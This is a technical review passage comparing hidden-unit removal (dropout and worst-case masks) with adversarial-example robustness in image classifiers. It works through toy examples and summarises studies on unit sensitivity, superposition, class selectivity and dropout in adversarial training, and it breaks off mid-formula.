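The four-unit network from the mask search example has a score of 1.8 and classifies correctly as long as the score is positive. Suppose an attacker can shift each activation by 0.3 in either direction, provided no activation falls below zero. The table compares the most harmful shifts with the effect of removing each unit on its own.

| Unit | Activation | Weight | Change in score if removed | Activation after shift | Change in score after shift |
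| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 1.7 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | +1 | 1.3 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.6 | −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.48 |
| 4 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.9 |

Together, the shifts lower the score by 1.98, to −0.18, and the classifier gets the input wrong. Unit 4 accounts for 45% of this fall, although removing it has no effect on the score for the unperturbed input. If the attacker couldn't switch it on, the score would fall only to 0.72 and the prediction would be correct.

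Training against worst-case masks can't correct this weakness on an example where unit 4 is silent, because removing the unit doesn't change the loss and its outgoing weight receives no gradient. Adversarial training can switch the unit on by perturbing the input, and then move the weight of −3 toward zero.

Real attackers can rarely shift every activation as they like. If units 1 and 2 had the same incoming weights and differed only by an added constant, their activations would rise and fall together. Their effects on the score would cancel, and the remaining shifts would leave the score at 0.42. Removal doesn't have this restriction, because we can remove unit 1 and keep unit 2.

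The first-order formula for inputs also often misses the silent unit. A very small change to the input usually leaves a silent ReLU unit silent, in which case ∇ₓhᵢ is zero. If unit 4 has a weighted sum of −0.1, the perturbation must raise the sum by 0.4 to produce an activation of 0.3. FGSM uses a single gradient, which contains no information about this possible activation. PGD can use the unit if an earlier step happens to switch it on.

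### Copying units without changing the function

A simple construction, again not from the literature, makes a network less vulnerable to the removal of a single unit without changing its adversarial examples. It replaces each hidden unit with c copies that have the same incoming weights, and divides the outgoing weights by c. The new network gives the same output as the old one for every input, so it has the same adversarial examples. But removing one copy damages the score only 1/c as much as removing the original unit did.

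With ten copies of each unit, the example network has 40 units. Removing unit 1 from the original network lowers the score from 1.8 to −0.2. Removing one of its copies lowers the score only to 1.6, and the search has to remove all ten to reach −0.2.

This advantage disappears if the budget is a share of the units. A 25% budget allows one removal among four units or ten among 40, and the damage is the same. With a small share, copying can make the network more fragile. A 10% budget allows no removals in the original network but allows four in the copied one, which lowers the score to 1.0. Adversarial dropout sets its budget as a share of the layer, so copying units alone doesn't protect a network against the search.

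Copying a unit does help against random dropout at a fixed rate. Each copy is dropped independently, so the random variation in their total contribution averages out. In the linear regression model, the penalty from random dropout depends on the square of each feature's contribution, and splitting a feature into c equal copies divides the penalty by c. A network can therefore become robust to random dropout by spreading its computation over similar units, without removing any adversarial examples.

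It is just as easy to make a network more fragile to unit removal without changing its adversarial examples. One way is to add two units with identical incoming weights and outgoing weights of 1 and −1. Their contributions cancel for every input, so the function doesn't change. But if both units have an activation of 5 on the example above, removing the one with the positive outgoing weight lowers the score from 1.8 to −3.2.

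A network can also resist the removal of a large share of its units and still be vulnerable to tiny input changes. Suppose 100 identical units contribute 0.02 each and the upper part of the network subtracts 1 from their sum, which leaves a score of 1. Removing any quarter of the units leaves a score of 0.5. But if the incoming weights are large enough, a tiny change to the input can reduce all the activations by more than half and make the score negative.

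Adversarial examples depend only on the function a network computes, while the effect of removing units depends on how the network computes it. A network can therefore be robust to adversarial examples but not to unit removal, or the reverse. If trained networks tend to be robust to both or to neither, the cause must be the data or the training method.

Some experiments fit this argument. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks on MNIST from different random starting points and combined them into an ensemble. FGSM with ε = 0.25 made the ensemble misclassify 91.1% of the images, about the same as for a single network, even though losing one member should matter little to the ensemble. When the attack targeted only one member, the ensemble still misclassified 87.9%.

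Engineers who study hardware faults have asked whether adversarial training also makes networks tolerate internal damage. *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem* (2018) contrasts modern networks' possible tolerance of internal faults with their poor tolerance of altered inputs. *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings* (Duddu, Pillai and colleagues, 2019) reports that adversarial training lowers fault tolerance. However, it uses the gap between training and test accuracy, which measures overfitting and is only a rough guide to what happens when units fail.

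Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, tested damage by setting randomly chosen weights to zero in a small network trained on MNIST. With no weights missing, the adversarially trained network had 91% accuracy under PGD with ε = 0.3. But as the share of missing weights passed 20%, its clean accuracy fell noticeably faster than that of an ordinarily trained network. With 40% missing, its clean accuracy averaged 70% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 31 points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Zeroing random weights is also a different test from removing chosen units. Still, the result suggests that resistance to input attacks does not automatically bring resistance to internal damage.

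### Two meanings of redundancy

Redundancy seems to protect a network against the loss of hidden units, because other units can take over from a missing one. Duddu and colleagues describe this as a standard principle of fault tolerance, in which computation is spread evenly over the units so that no single loss matters much. But in *One Bit Matters*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2018) argue that adversarial examples are possible because of redundancy.

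Wang and colleagues use "redundancy" to mean information that has no bearing on the answer. In their simplest example, a small network has to decide whether two binary inputs are equal, and it also receives an irrelevant third input. They tried weights of −1, 0 and 1 on the two connections from the third input. The network was always right when both weights were zero, and every other combination gave wrong answers for four or six of the eight possible inputs.

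For a general classifier, they write T(X) for the features that the last layer uses and define

redundancy = entropy of T(X) − entropy of T_min(X)

Entropy measures information in bits, and T_min is the most compact set of features that keeps all the information the input contains about the class. The theorem states that if a set of features T keeps all this information and adversarial examples exist, then T is not the most compact choice. Adversarial examples therefore require some redundancy, but the theorem doesn't show that redundancy is sufficient.

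The proof makes the features more compact by giving each adversarial example those of an ordinary one. According to the proof, this lowers the entropy, but the proof doesn't show that the new features keep all the information about the class. They do if both examples truly belong to the same class and the original features identify that class with certainty. In addition, the entropy falls only if adversarial examples have a nonzero probability of occurring in the data, which may not be true of carefully constructed images.

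Copied units are not redundant in this sense. The activation of one copy determines the activations of all the others, so the copies add no entropy. A network can therefore discard irrelevant information while keeping backup units that protect it against removal, so the two claims about redundancy are compatible.

The experiments in *One Bit Matters* moderately support the theory. Wang and colleagues trained networks with different proportions of adversarial examples and estimated the entropy of their last-layer features. The more robust networks had lower entropy on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. But adversarial training changes many other properties of a network, so this doesn't show that lower entropy caused the robustness. The theory also predicts that adversarial images contain more information than ordinary ones. FGSM images from CIFAR-10 did compress less well, averaging 872 bytes compared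 with 741 for the originals, but for a stronger attack the difference was only 0.2 bytes.

### Single units and other directions

Removal treats each hidden unit as a separate part of the network, and experiments by Szegedy and colleagues cast doubt on this. They found that the images that most activated a given unit shared recognisable features, such as a curved stroke in a certain position. They then tested random directions in activation space, which are random weighted combinations of all the units in a layer, and the highest-scoring images had just as much in common. This held for both a network trained on MNIST and AlexNet, a larger network for photographs.

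Szegedy and colleagues concluded that semantic information lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual units. They judged the images by eye and gave no numerical measure, so they could have missed a real difference between units and random directions. Srivastava and colleagues found that units trained with random dropout detected recognisable strokes on their own, which suggests that whether individual units carry semantic information also depends on the training method.

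If units are not special, the damage from removing them depends partly on an arbitrary choice of axes. For example, suppose two linear units each have an activation of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1. The score is 2, and removing either unit reduces it to 1. Rotating the activations and weights by 45 degrees gives the first unit an activation and a weight of √2 and the second unit 0 for both. The network still computes the same function, so the score is still 2. But removing the first unit now reduces the score to 0, and removing the second has no effect. This example, also constructed for the comparison, doesn't carry over fully to ReLU units. ReLU acts on each unit separately, so rotating the layer would usually change the function, which gives individual units at least some special status.

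Removing a direction can do much more damage than removing a unit. To remove a direction v of length 1, subtract from the activations h their component along v. If w is the vector of outgoing weights, the score falls by (h · v)(w · v). The largest possible fall is

(‖h‖ · ‖w‖ + h · w) / 2

which is 5.1 in the four-unit network, compared with 2 for the worst single unit. However, the worst direction gives unit 3 a negative activation, which a ReLU unit can't produce. It also switches on unit 4, as the input attack did.

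The superposition hypothesis is that a network can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, which distinguishes 1,000 classes using a final representation of 512 numbers. Ordinary images activate few features at a time, so the overlaps do little harm. But an attacker can construct an image that activates an unusual combination of features whose overlaps add up to activate a target feature. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) describes how these unwanted activations can pass from one layer to the next.

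If the hypothesis is right, a single unit carries small parts of many features, and removing it would disturb all of them at once, each in proportion to its share of that unit. Even if the network lost no feature completely, the errors in several features could combine to change the predicted class.

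## Experiments on individual vulnerable units

An adversarial example can do harm through a hidden unit only if it changes the unit's activation and that change affects the output. Several groups have tested whether a few units in trained networks account for most of the harm. They intervened on the units in different ways, and the answer depends on the intervention, the network and the attack.

### How far one unit must move

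Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, measure a unit's sensitivity by the smallest change to its activation that makes the network misclassify a given input while the other units stay fixed. They call this change Δ, so a sensitive unit has a small Δ. In the last hidden layer it has a simple formula. If the correct class y leads a rival class c by a margin M, and unit i has outgoing weights w(i, y) and w(i, c) to the two classes, then

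Δ = M / (w(i, c) − w(i, y))

Unlike the influence score, Δ doesn't depend on how active the unit is. In the four-unit network used earlier, the score is 1.8 and the weights are 1, −1, 1.6 and −3, so reaching the decision boundary by changing one unit alone would take a change in activation of −1.8, +1.8, −1.125 or +0.6, respectively. Unit 4 is the most sensitive, although it is inactive and removing it has no effect. Units 1 and 2 are the least sensitive, but unit 1 is the only unit whose removal causes an error.

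To attack an image through one unit, Suri and Evans compute the output the network would give if that unit shifted by Δ. They then use gradient descent to look for an altered image, within the usual budget, that produces the same output. An attack on k units repeats this search separately for each of the k most sensitive units and succeeds if any search does. The table compares these attacks with PGD, using 100 steps and 20 restarts, on VGG-19 (a convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). The L∞ budgets were 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

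| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD success (%) | 1 unit (%) | 4 units (%) | 16 units (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 93.0 | 99.9 | 34.1 | 74.9 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training (L∞) | 78.3 | 50.7 | 15.7 | 33.2 | 47.9 |
| CIFAR-10, sensitivity penalty | 92.9 | 49.5 | 27.4 | 56.9 | 66.9 |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 76.1 | 99.9 | 98.1 | 100 | 100 |
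| ImageNet, adversarial training (L∞) | 62.4 | 62.3 | 31.9 | 44.4 | 48.6 |

On the ordinary ImageNet network, targeting one unit worked almost as well as PGD. On CIFAR-10 it worked only about a third of the time, and Suri and Evans had to try 16 units to match PGD.

These successes don't show that the altered images act through the chosen unit. The search compares outputs, not activations, and the last hidden layer of VGG-19 has 512 units feeding only ten outputs, which means many different changes to the layer produce the same outputs. In the adversarially trained networks, success fell as Δ grew, as expected, but only for roughly the first 400 units. The remaining units barely vary across the dataset, so an image is unlikely to move them by Δ. Searches aimed at them still found adversarial examples, which must have worked mainly through other units.

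Suri and Evans also found similar distributions of Δ in the ordinary and adversarially trained versions of VGG-19, with many sensitive units in both. They compared scaled values, which would hide a uniform change. *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (2019) uses "sensitivity" differently, to mean how much a unit's activation changes when PGD alters the image, and reports that adversarial training reduces it. Perhaps adversarial training mostly makes units' activations harder to change and leaves the output about as dependent on those units as before. In that case, it would do little to protect a network against their removal.

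### A penalty on sensitive units

The network in the third row of the table had an extra term in its training loss to make its units less sensitive. Raising the smallest Δ directly doesn't work well, because the network can simply inflate its class scores or shrink its weights. Suri and Evans instead penalise two quantities, each averaged over the units where it is largest. One is the difference between a unit's outgoing weight to the correct class and its weights to the others. The other is

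|zᵢ · (w(i, y) − w(i, c))| / Σ z

where zᵢ is the unit's activation and Σ z is the total activation of the layer. The numerator is exactly how much the margin would change if the unit were missing. So although Suri and Evans don't draw the connection, this part of their penalty resembles adversarial dropout in the last hidden layer, without the search.

The penalty lowered PGD's success rate from 99.9% to 49.5%, about as much as adversarial training, but with almost no loss of clean accuracy or extra training time. Under an L2 budget of 0.5, the rate fell from 97.8% to 40.8%. If these figures were reliable, they would be good evidence that reducing a network's dependence on single units also protects it from adversarial examples.

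However, the 16-unit attack succeeded on 66.9% of images, 17 points more than PGD. On the other networks it did no better than PGD, except on ImageNet, where it did 0.1 points better. PGD should do at least as well as an attack limited to 16 targets, unless the penalty has made the gradient a poor guide to the worst perturbation. Suri and Evans also report that adversarial examples made for an ordinary network often fooled the regularised one. This is another common sign of misleading gradients, though they suspect it happened because the two networks have similar decision boundaries. Either way, testing with PGD overestimates this network's robustness, and a better attack might show that it is below the 33% measured with the 16-unit attack. Suri and Evans don't claim state-of-the-art robustness, and they report that removing the most sensitive units from a trained network didn't help either.

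### Removing kernels and replacing activations

*Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (2022) compares the effects of kernel removal and adversarial attack in ResNets trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The experiments focus on the first layer, where each kernel, a small grid of weights that slides over the image, produces one channel. The researchers removed one kernel at a time and measured the network's accuracy. They classed a kernel as fragile if accuracy without it was below the average across all removals. They then attacked the test images with FGSM and measured how much each kernel's output changed.

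In a ResNet-50, 37% of the kernels were fragile, and for about 89% of the images these kernels moved further on average than the others. The paper's results section gives these figures for a network trained on MNIST for 10 passes, but its conclusion gives them for one trained on CIFAR-10 for 50 passes.

The kernels that the network relied on were therefore also the ones whose outputs FGSM changed most, but this may only reflect the size of their weights. A convolution is linear, so doubling a kernel's weights doubles both its output and how much that output shifts for any given change to the image. Removing a kernel with larger weights could easily affect the network more, too. If so, random noise would produce the same pattern as FGSM, and the study has no random-noise control.

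The researchers also tried a defence that simplified the weights of the less important kernels and amplified the fragile ones. They report better resistance to FGSM in a lightly trained network, but they tested no stronger attack. Amplifying a linear kernel multiplies the perturbation as much as the signal, so it is not obvious why that step would help.

Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested the effect of individual channels more directly. They ran each image through the network in its clean and adversarial versions and recorded the first-layer activations, h and h′. They then replaced selected channels of h with those of h′:

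h ⊙ m + h′ ⊙ (1 − m)

The mask m is 0 for the replaced channels and 1 for the others. If h′ were zero, the replacement would be ordinary removal. Only the replaced channels carry the effects of the attack, so any new error must come from them.

The main attack was Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. In a ResNet-20 with 16 first-layer channels, tested on CIFAR-10, replacing one channel lowered accuracy by up to 19 points. Replacing the worst three lowered it by 98 points, although most of the 560 possible sets of three did little harm. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, replacing four of the 32 channels in an EfficientNetV2 could lower accuracy by more than 50 points. A small network that separated handwritten 3s from 7s failed badly only when almost half its channels were replaced.

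With two other attacks, Carlini and Wagner's attack and HopSkipJump, Coppola and Lee had to replace nearly all the channels to cause similar damage. Those attacks look for the smallest change that causes an error, so they stop close to the decision boundary, and a few clean channels may be enough to restore the right answer. Auto-PGD raises the loss as far as its budget allows. The three-channel result is therefore probably due as much to Auto-PGD going further than an error requires as to the network itself. Still, the sets of channels that changed the class scores most were nearly the same under all three attacks.

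Coppola and Lee found that the most vulnerable channels tended to have larger kernels, which fits the explanation based on size. They replaced channels but didn't remove any, so their results don't show whether the network also depends most on these channels when processing clean images.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) switches units off to see which ones matter for recognising a class, and interprets adversarial attacks as attacks on those units. Some overlap between the important units and the attacked ones is to be expected, because an attack has to lower the correct class's score relative to the others, and it can do this by weakening the units that support that class.

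### Units that respond to one class

Some units respond strongly to one class and weakly to the rest. Researchers have disagreed about whether these class-selective units matter. Some earlier work found them unimportant or even harmful, but *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) removed units and found that highly selective ones are crucial for recognising specific classes.

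Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, changed selectivity during training to see how it affects robustness. Their selectivity index for a unit is

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its mean activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its mean activation for all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else has an index of 0.5. They added the average index to the loss with an adjustable weight, so that training could either reward or discourage selectivity. They used ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with 20 networks per setting for the two smaller designs and five for ResNet-50.

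Less selective networks did better on images with ordinary corruptions such as blur. For ResNet-18, average accuracy on corrupted images rose from 13.5% to 17% at the best setting. Under FGSM and PGD attacks, however, networks lost less accuracy as their selectivity increased, except that very high selectivity damaged ResNet-20's accuracy so much that this pattern did not hold.

Training for robustness also changed selectivity. Training on PGD examples raised it, while AugMix, an image augmentation method that improves robustness to corrupted images, lowered it. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that units in less selective networks respond to small input changes more consistently across images, which an attacker can exploit. Attacks on those networks also changed early-layer activations along more dimensions.

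Leavitt and Morcos used a PGD attack with steps of 0.0001 and a budget of 16/255. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a pixel needs over 600 steps to move by the full budget, so an attack with fewer steps would not have tested the networks at that budget. They did check whether misleading gradients could explain the advantage of selective networks, and concluded that the gradients couldn't fully explain it.

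The result matters for worst-case masks because spreading information over many units is an obvious way to survive the loss of a few. If spreading also makes the units less selective, it could make the network more robust to random corruption but less robust to attack. This link is speculative because the experiment didn't remove any units. In Park and colleagues' recurrent network, adversarial dropout spread the search's removals evenly over the layer, but this doesn't show that the units became less selective, since units can be equally important overall while each serves a different class.

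*Concept-Monitor* (2023) reports a result that seems to conflict with Leavitt and Morcos. In a ResNet-18 trained normally on CIFAR-10, many units near the output detected whole classes, including 15 for dogs, 11 for cars and 10 for cats. An adversarially trained version didn't develop many such units, but had 30 that detected colours, compared with two in the ordinary network. The two results may be compatible because the studies measured different things. For instance, a unit that detects blue could respond mostly to ships, and so count as selective for ships without being a ship detector.

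### Features that adversarial training discards

Suppose two hidden units hold five features in superposition, with directions spaced evenly like the spokes of a wheel. When one feature is fully active, each of its neighbours appears to have an activation of 0.31, which the network can ignore with a threshold. An attacker who fully activates both neighbours of a feature raises its apparent activation to 0.62, which may be enough to cross the threshold.

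*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) introduced a small network for studying superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has hidden units. One version has 100 input features and 20 hidden units. It computes h = Wx and then tries to reconstruct the input as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). When each feature is usually zero, the network represents more of them. The paper found that vulnerability to adversarial examples closely tracks the number of features per hidden unit, but it leaves open how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice.

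*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* also found the reverse effect in the toy network, where adversarial training reduced superposition. The evidence from ResNet-18, a real network, is less direct. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activations as combinations of a few features, and found that they reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. They take this as a sign of less superposition, but they could not change superposition in ResNet-18 to test whether its robustness would change.

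Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, asked which features adversarial training removes. He used the toy network with 100 features and built the data so that 30 features were strong (values multiplied by 6) and 70 were weak (values multiplied by 0.2). He considered the weak features non-robust because a small perturbation can overwhelm them. After adversarial training, the network had discarded exactly those 70 features at all four levels of sparsity he tried. Ordinary training discarded none at the two highest levels, so adversarial training caused the removal at those levels.

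The exact match is less surprising given the size of the attack, whose budget was a tenth of the average input length. At the highest sparsity, about three strong features are active at a time with values near 5.7, so the budget is about 0.95, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. The budget was therefore several times what the attacker needed to create or erase any weak feature, so keeping that feature would have helped the network little. Elimadi notes that networks can be sensitive to the ratio between strong and weak features, and that reconstructing numbers is much simpler than classifying real images.

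He also reports that the features the network discards overlap more harmfully with other features than the ones it keeps do. The evidence for this is weaker. He counts a feature as discarded when its column of W has a length below 0.01, and he rescales the columns before measuring overlap, so the direction of a discarded feature may be mostly leftover noise. The printed formula also compares the 20 hidden units with one another instead of the 100 features, so it can't be the calculation behind the reported values.

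The discarded features are directions in the layer, and all 20 hidden units remain. Removing one unit might disturb fewer features when 30 are left instead of 100, but Elimadi didn't test this.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied attacks on a small linear classifier with more classes than hidden units. Their paper, *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, is a retitled version of the one behind the earlier ResNet-18 example. They derived the best perturbation for turning class j into class k, which changes each input according to how far that input moves the hidden layer towards k and away from j. Perturbations found by PGD closely matched this prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. This match is weak evidence for superposition, because the formula gives the best attack on any linear network.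 But the formula also shows that a single unit need not be responsible, because the attack moves the whole hidden layer in one direction.

They also found the predicted structure in attacks on image classifiers, after adding a narrow layer to force the features to overlap. They conclude that superposition is enough to create adversarial examples but isn't required.

### Missing sensors and noisy sensors

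*Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (Kurosawa, 2026) distinguishes tolerance of missing inputs from tolerance of noisy ones. Kurosawa trained networks to detect events in earthquake recordings, measurements from a fibre-optic cable in a borehole, and machine vibrations, using eight input channels in each case. During training, sensor-dropout set each channel to zero with probability 0.2. One of the networks, CEPHALON, has eight parallel branches and three output heads, so it can keep working when some of them fail.

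The table gives the AUC, a measure of detection quality where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The noise in the last column has about three times the power of the signal.

| Network | 4 of 8 sensors missing | 7 of 8 missing | Noise at −5 dB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CEPHALON | 0.982 | 0.586 | 0.899 |
| CEPHALON without sensor-dropout | 0.741 | 0.543 | 0.603 |
| Plain convolutional network | 0.986 | 0.744 | 0.512 |
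| Temporal convolutional network | 0.993 | 0.750 | 0.502 |
| Small transformer | 0.899 | 0.698 | 0.698 |

The two convolutional networks performed better than CEPHALON when sensors were missing, but no better than guessing in heavy noise. A network can tolerate losing half its inputs and still fail when all of them are present but noisy.

Sensor-dropout training contributed more to CEPHALON's performance in noise than its extra branches and heads did. Training it without sensor-dropout lowered its AUC at −5 dB from 0.899 to 0.603, while running it with only one branch and one head lowered it to 0.853. Kurosawa therefore calls the training method the dominant cause. But the convolutional networks failed despite the same training, so, as he acknowledges, sensor-dropout seems to help with noise only in combination with some other part of CEPHALON's design.

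The main tests remove input channels rather than hidden units, and both the missing sensors and the noise are random. Because no attacker chooses them, the results support only a loose analogy with worst-case masks and adversarial examples.

### Removing units from adversarially trained networks

No published experiment appears to test directly whether adversarial training helps a network withstand the loss of its most important hidden units. Such a test would require an ordinary and an adversarially trained network of the same design, and a search for the most damaging dropout masks in each.

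The closest evidence is still Dangarikar and Merkel's test, in which randomly losing weights harmed an adversarially trained network more than an ordinary one. They expected pruning, which permanently removes weights, to make these losses more harmful, but it had little effect.

A fair comparison would also have to account for units that are never active. *Equivalent and Approximate Transformations of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) examined small networks trained on PGD examples with a penalty on the size of the weights. More than 40% of their hidden units were inactive for every allowed input, so deleting them would not change the output. In a layer of 100 units, a flip budget of 10% lets a search remove ten. If 40 units are always inactive, the search can use all ten flips on the other 60 and remove a sixth of the active units, compared with a tenth in a layer where every unit is active.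 An adversarially trained network could then look more fragile only because it has fewer active units.

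## Dropout during training as protection against attacks

A network normally uses all its units at test time, so dropout during training can protect it from adversarial examples only by changing the weights it learns. Random dropout on its own seems to give no protection. It can help within adversarial training, where it keeps a version of that defence that needs less computation from breaking down. Nobody seems to have tested networks trained with worst-case masks against strong attacks on their inputs.

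### Random dropout on its own

Goodfellow and colleagues say that general strategies such as dropout, pretraining and model averaging don't make a network significantly less vulnerable. For example, their maxout network, a type they trained with dropout, failed on 89.4% of FGSM examples. But that figure doesn't show whether dropout helped a little, because it isn't compared with the error rate of the same network trained without dropout.

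A constructed example with linear regression suggests why dropout might not help. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the dropout penalty is Σⱼ xⱼ²wⱼ². Suppose an image has 100 pixels, all equal to 1, and the weights have to add up to 1. Putting all the weight on one pixel gives a penalty of 1, while spreading it evenly gives 0.01, so dropout strongly favours spreading. But an attacker who can change every pixel by 0.1 can move the output by 0.1 in both cases, because the change depends only on the sum of the absolute weights. Under an L2 budget of 0.1, spreading the weight reduces the largest possible change from 0.1 to 0.01. In this model, dropout therefore gives some protection under the L2 norm but none under L∞, the norm used in most of the experiments below.

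*Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) makes a more direct comparison. It proposes removing units while the network is in use, but it also tests networks that use dropout only in training. A ResNet-20 trained without dropout classified 89.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. FGSM lowered this to 66.3% when it could change each colour value by 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, and to 56.4% when it could change each by 2. Dhillon and colleagues also trained networks of the same design with several dropout rates and attacked them with all their units present. These networks performed much like the original and were no more robust.

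The comparison is imperfect because the dropout networks trained for 250 passes through the data and the original for 150, and the paper gives the results only as curves. But FGSM is a weak attack, and a defence that gains nothing against it is unlikely to do better against PGD. Adversarial training did help the same design, raising accuracy with changes of up to 2 from 56.4% to 70.9%, although clean accuracy fell to 75.0%.

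Dhillon and colleagues suspect that dropout gives so little protection because training pushes the network to compute a similar function under every mask. This agreement helps reduce clean error, but it does not remove adversarial examples, because subnetworks that compute nearly the same function will also share most of them.

In a draft paper, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) studied small networks that separate malicious internet traffic from harmless traffic. They tested about 2,200 configurations, with one to five hidden layers, 12 to 123 input features, one of three activation functions, and either no dropout or a dropout rate of 0.5. They attacked the networks with FGSM, PGD and a multi-step version of FGSM without PGD's random start, and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of adversarial examples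 that turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

Dropout barely changed this rate. The deepest network did slightly better with it, but the 95% confidence intervals overlapped heavily. The averages seem to combine easy and hard settings, with different attack budgets and numbers of features, which widens the intervals and could hide a small, consistent benefit. Comparing each network with an otherwise identical one trained with dropout would be more sensitive. Still, a large benefit would have been visible, as the effects of the number of layers and the activation function were.

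### Dropout in single-step adversarial training

Adversarial training is much faster with FGSM than with PGD, but networks trained with FGSM can fail completely against PGD attacks. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling*, studied when this failure begins and used dropout to prevent it.

During training, they tracked the ratio

R = loss on the FGSM images / loss on the same images without the attack

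If R is above 1, the attack is still doing harm. On MNIST, R rose at first, then fell quickly and was below 1 after about 2,000 updates. From then on, the FGSM perturbations made the images easier to classify, so the network was no longer learning to resist attacks. Meanwhile, its loss was rising on FGSM images made with a separate, ordinarily trained network, so it hadn't become robust. It had learned a loss surface on which the gradient at the original image no longer pointed in a harmful direction. Researchers call this gradient masking, which is unrelated to dropout masks. With PGD training, R rose and then levelled off.

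Vivek and Babu interpret the failure as overfitting to the FGSM attack, and dropout is a standard remedy for overfitting. Dropout is usually applied at a fixed rate after the fully connected layers only, and this made little difference. Dropout after every nonlinear layer, including the convolutional ones, made the network much more robust. On MNIST, accuracy under PGD was highest at a dropout rate of 0.4. Higher rates lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

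The best fixed rate depends on the network and is hard to find, so they start with a high rate and reduce it:

p(t) = max(0, P · (1 − t/(rT)))

Here t is the current update, T is the total number of updates, P is the starting rate, and r is the fraction of training after which dropout ends. The CIFAR-10 experiment used P = 0.5 and r = 0.5 over 100 passes through the data, so the rate falls to 0.25 after 25 passes and is zero from the 50th pass onwards. At each update, the program makes FGSM examples with the current network, trains on those examples alone and lowers the rate.

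The table shows their results for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and seven PGD steps. TRADES is a form of multi-step adversarial training with an extra term that smooths the network's output.

| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under FGSM (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Seconds per pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 94.75 | 28.16 | 0.03 | 104 |
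| FGSM | 94.04 | 98.54 | 0.09 | 159 |
| FGSM with scheduled dropout | 82.01 | 51.99 | 45.66 ± 1.26 | 187 |
| PGD | 85.70 | 53.96 | 47.23 | 820 |
| TRADES | 87.20 | 56.34 | 50.03 | 1,558 |

The network trained on FGSM alone was more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, as a ratio below 1 would suggest. Adding scheduled dropout raised its accuracy under PGD from almost zero to 45.66% but lowered its clean accuracy by 12 points. The accuracy under PGD was within 1.6 points of that from PGD training, which took more than four times as long. The gap was larger on MNIST (3.6 points) and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images (5.7 points), so Vivek and Babu's claim that the two methods perform equally well is somewhat overstated.

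The robustness comes from the adversarial examples, not from dropout itself. When Vivek and Babu trained the MNIST network on clean images with dropout in the same places, it gained no significant robustness. Dropout seems to keep the FGSM examples harmful enough for the network to learn from. The early stages of training must be the critical ones, as Vivek and Babu argue, because the CIFAR-10 network remains robust even though the second half of its training uses no dropout.

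Overfitting may not be the whole explanation. *FreeLB* (2019), a paper on adversarial training for language models, notes that each new dropout mask creates a different network, so a perturbation computed under one mask is not the worst one under the next. This mismatch could be useful in single-step training. If the program draws a new mask after making an FGSM example, the network can't easily learn to distort the gradient the attack used. Vivek and Babu's algorithm doesn't specify whether the mask changes at this point, so this explanation remains a guess.

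Gradient masking could also have inflated the robust accuracy of the new method, and Vivek and Babu checked for this in several ways. With more PGD steps, accuracy fell slightly and then levelled off. Attacks made with other networks did less damage than attacks on the network itself, and a large enough perturbation reduced accuracy to zero. The small perturbations they found with Carlini and Wagner's attack had an average L2 norm of 0.71 for the network with scheduled dropout, 0.88 for the PGD-trained network and only 0.10 for the one trained on FGSM alone. These checks make it unlikely that gradient masking accounts for most of the robustness, although a stronger attack would probably lower the 45.66% robust accuracy.

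### Choosing units by image content

Random dropout treats every unit alike. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning*, drop units according to the part of the image they respond to. Convolutional networks often rely on texture more than shape, and earlier work had linked this to poor robustness. Shi and colleagues therefore remove units more often where the image is repetitive. For each patch of a layer's input, they estimate the self-information

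I = −log q(patch)

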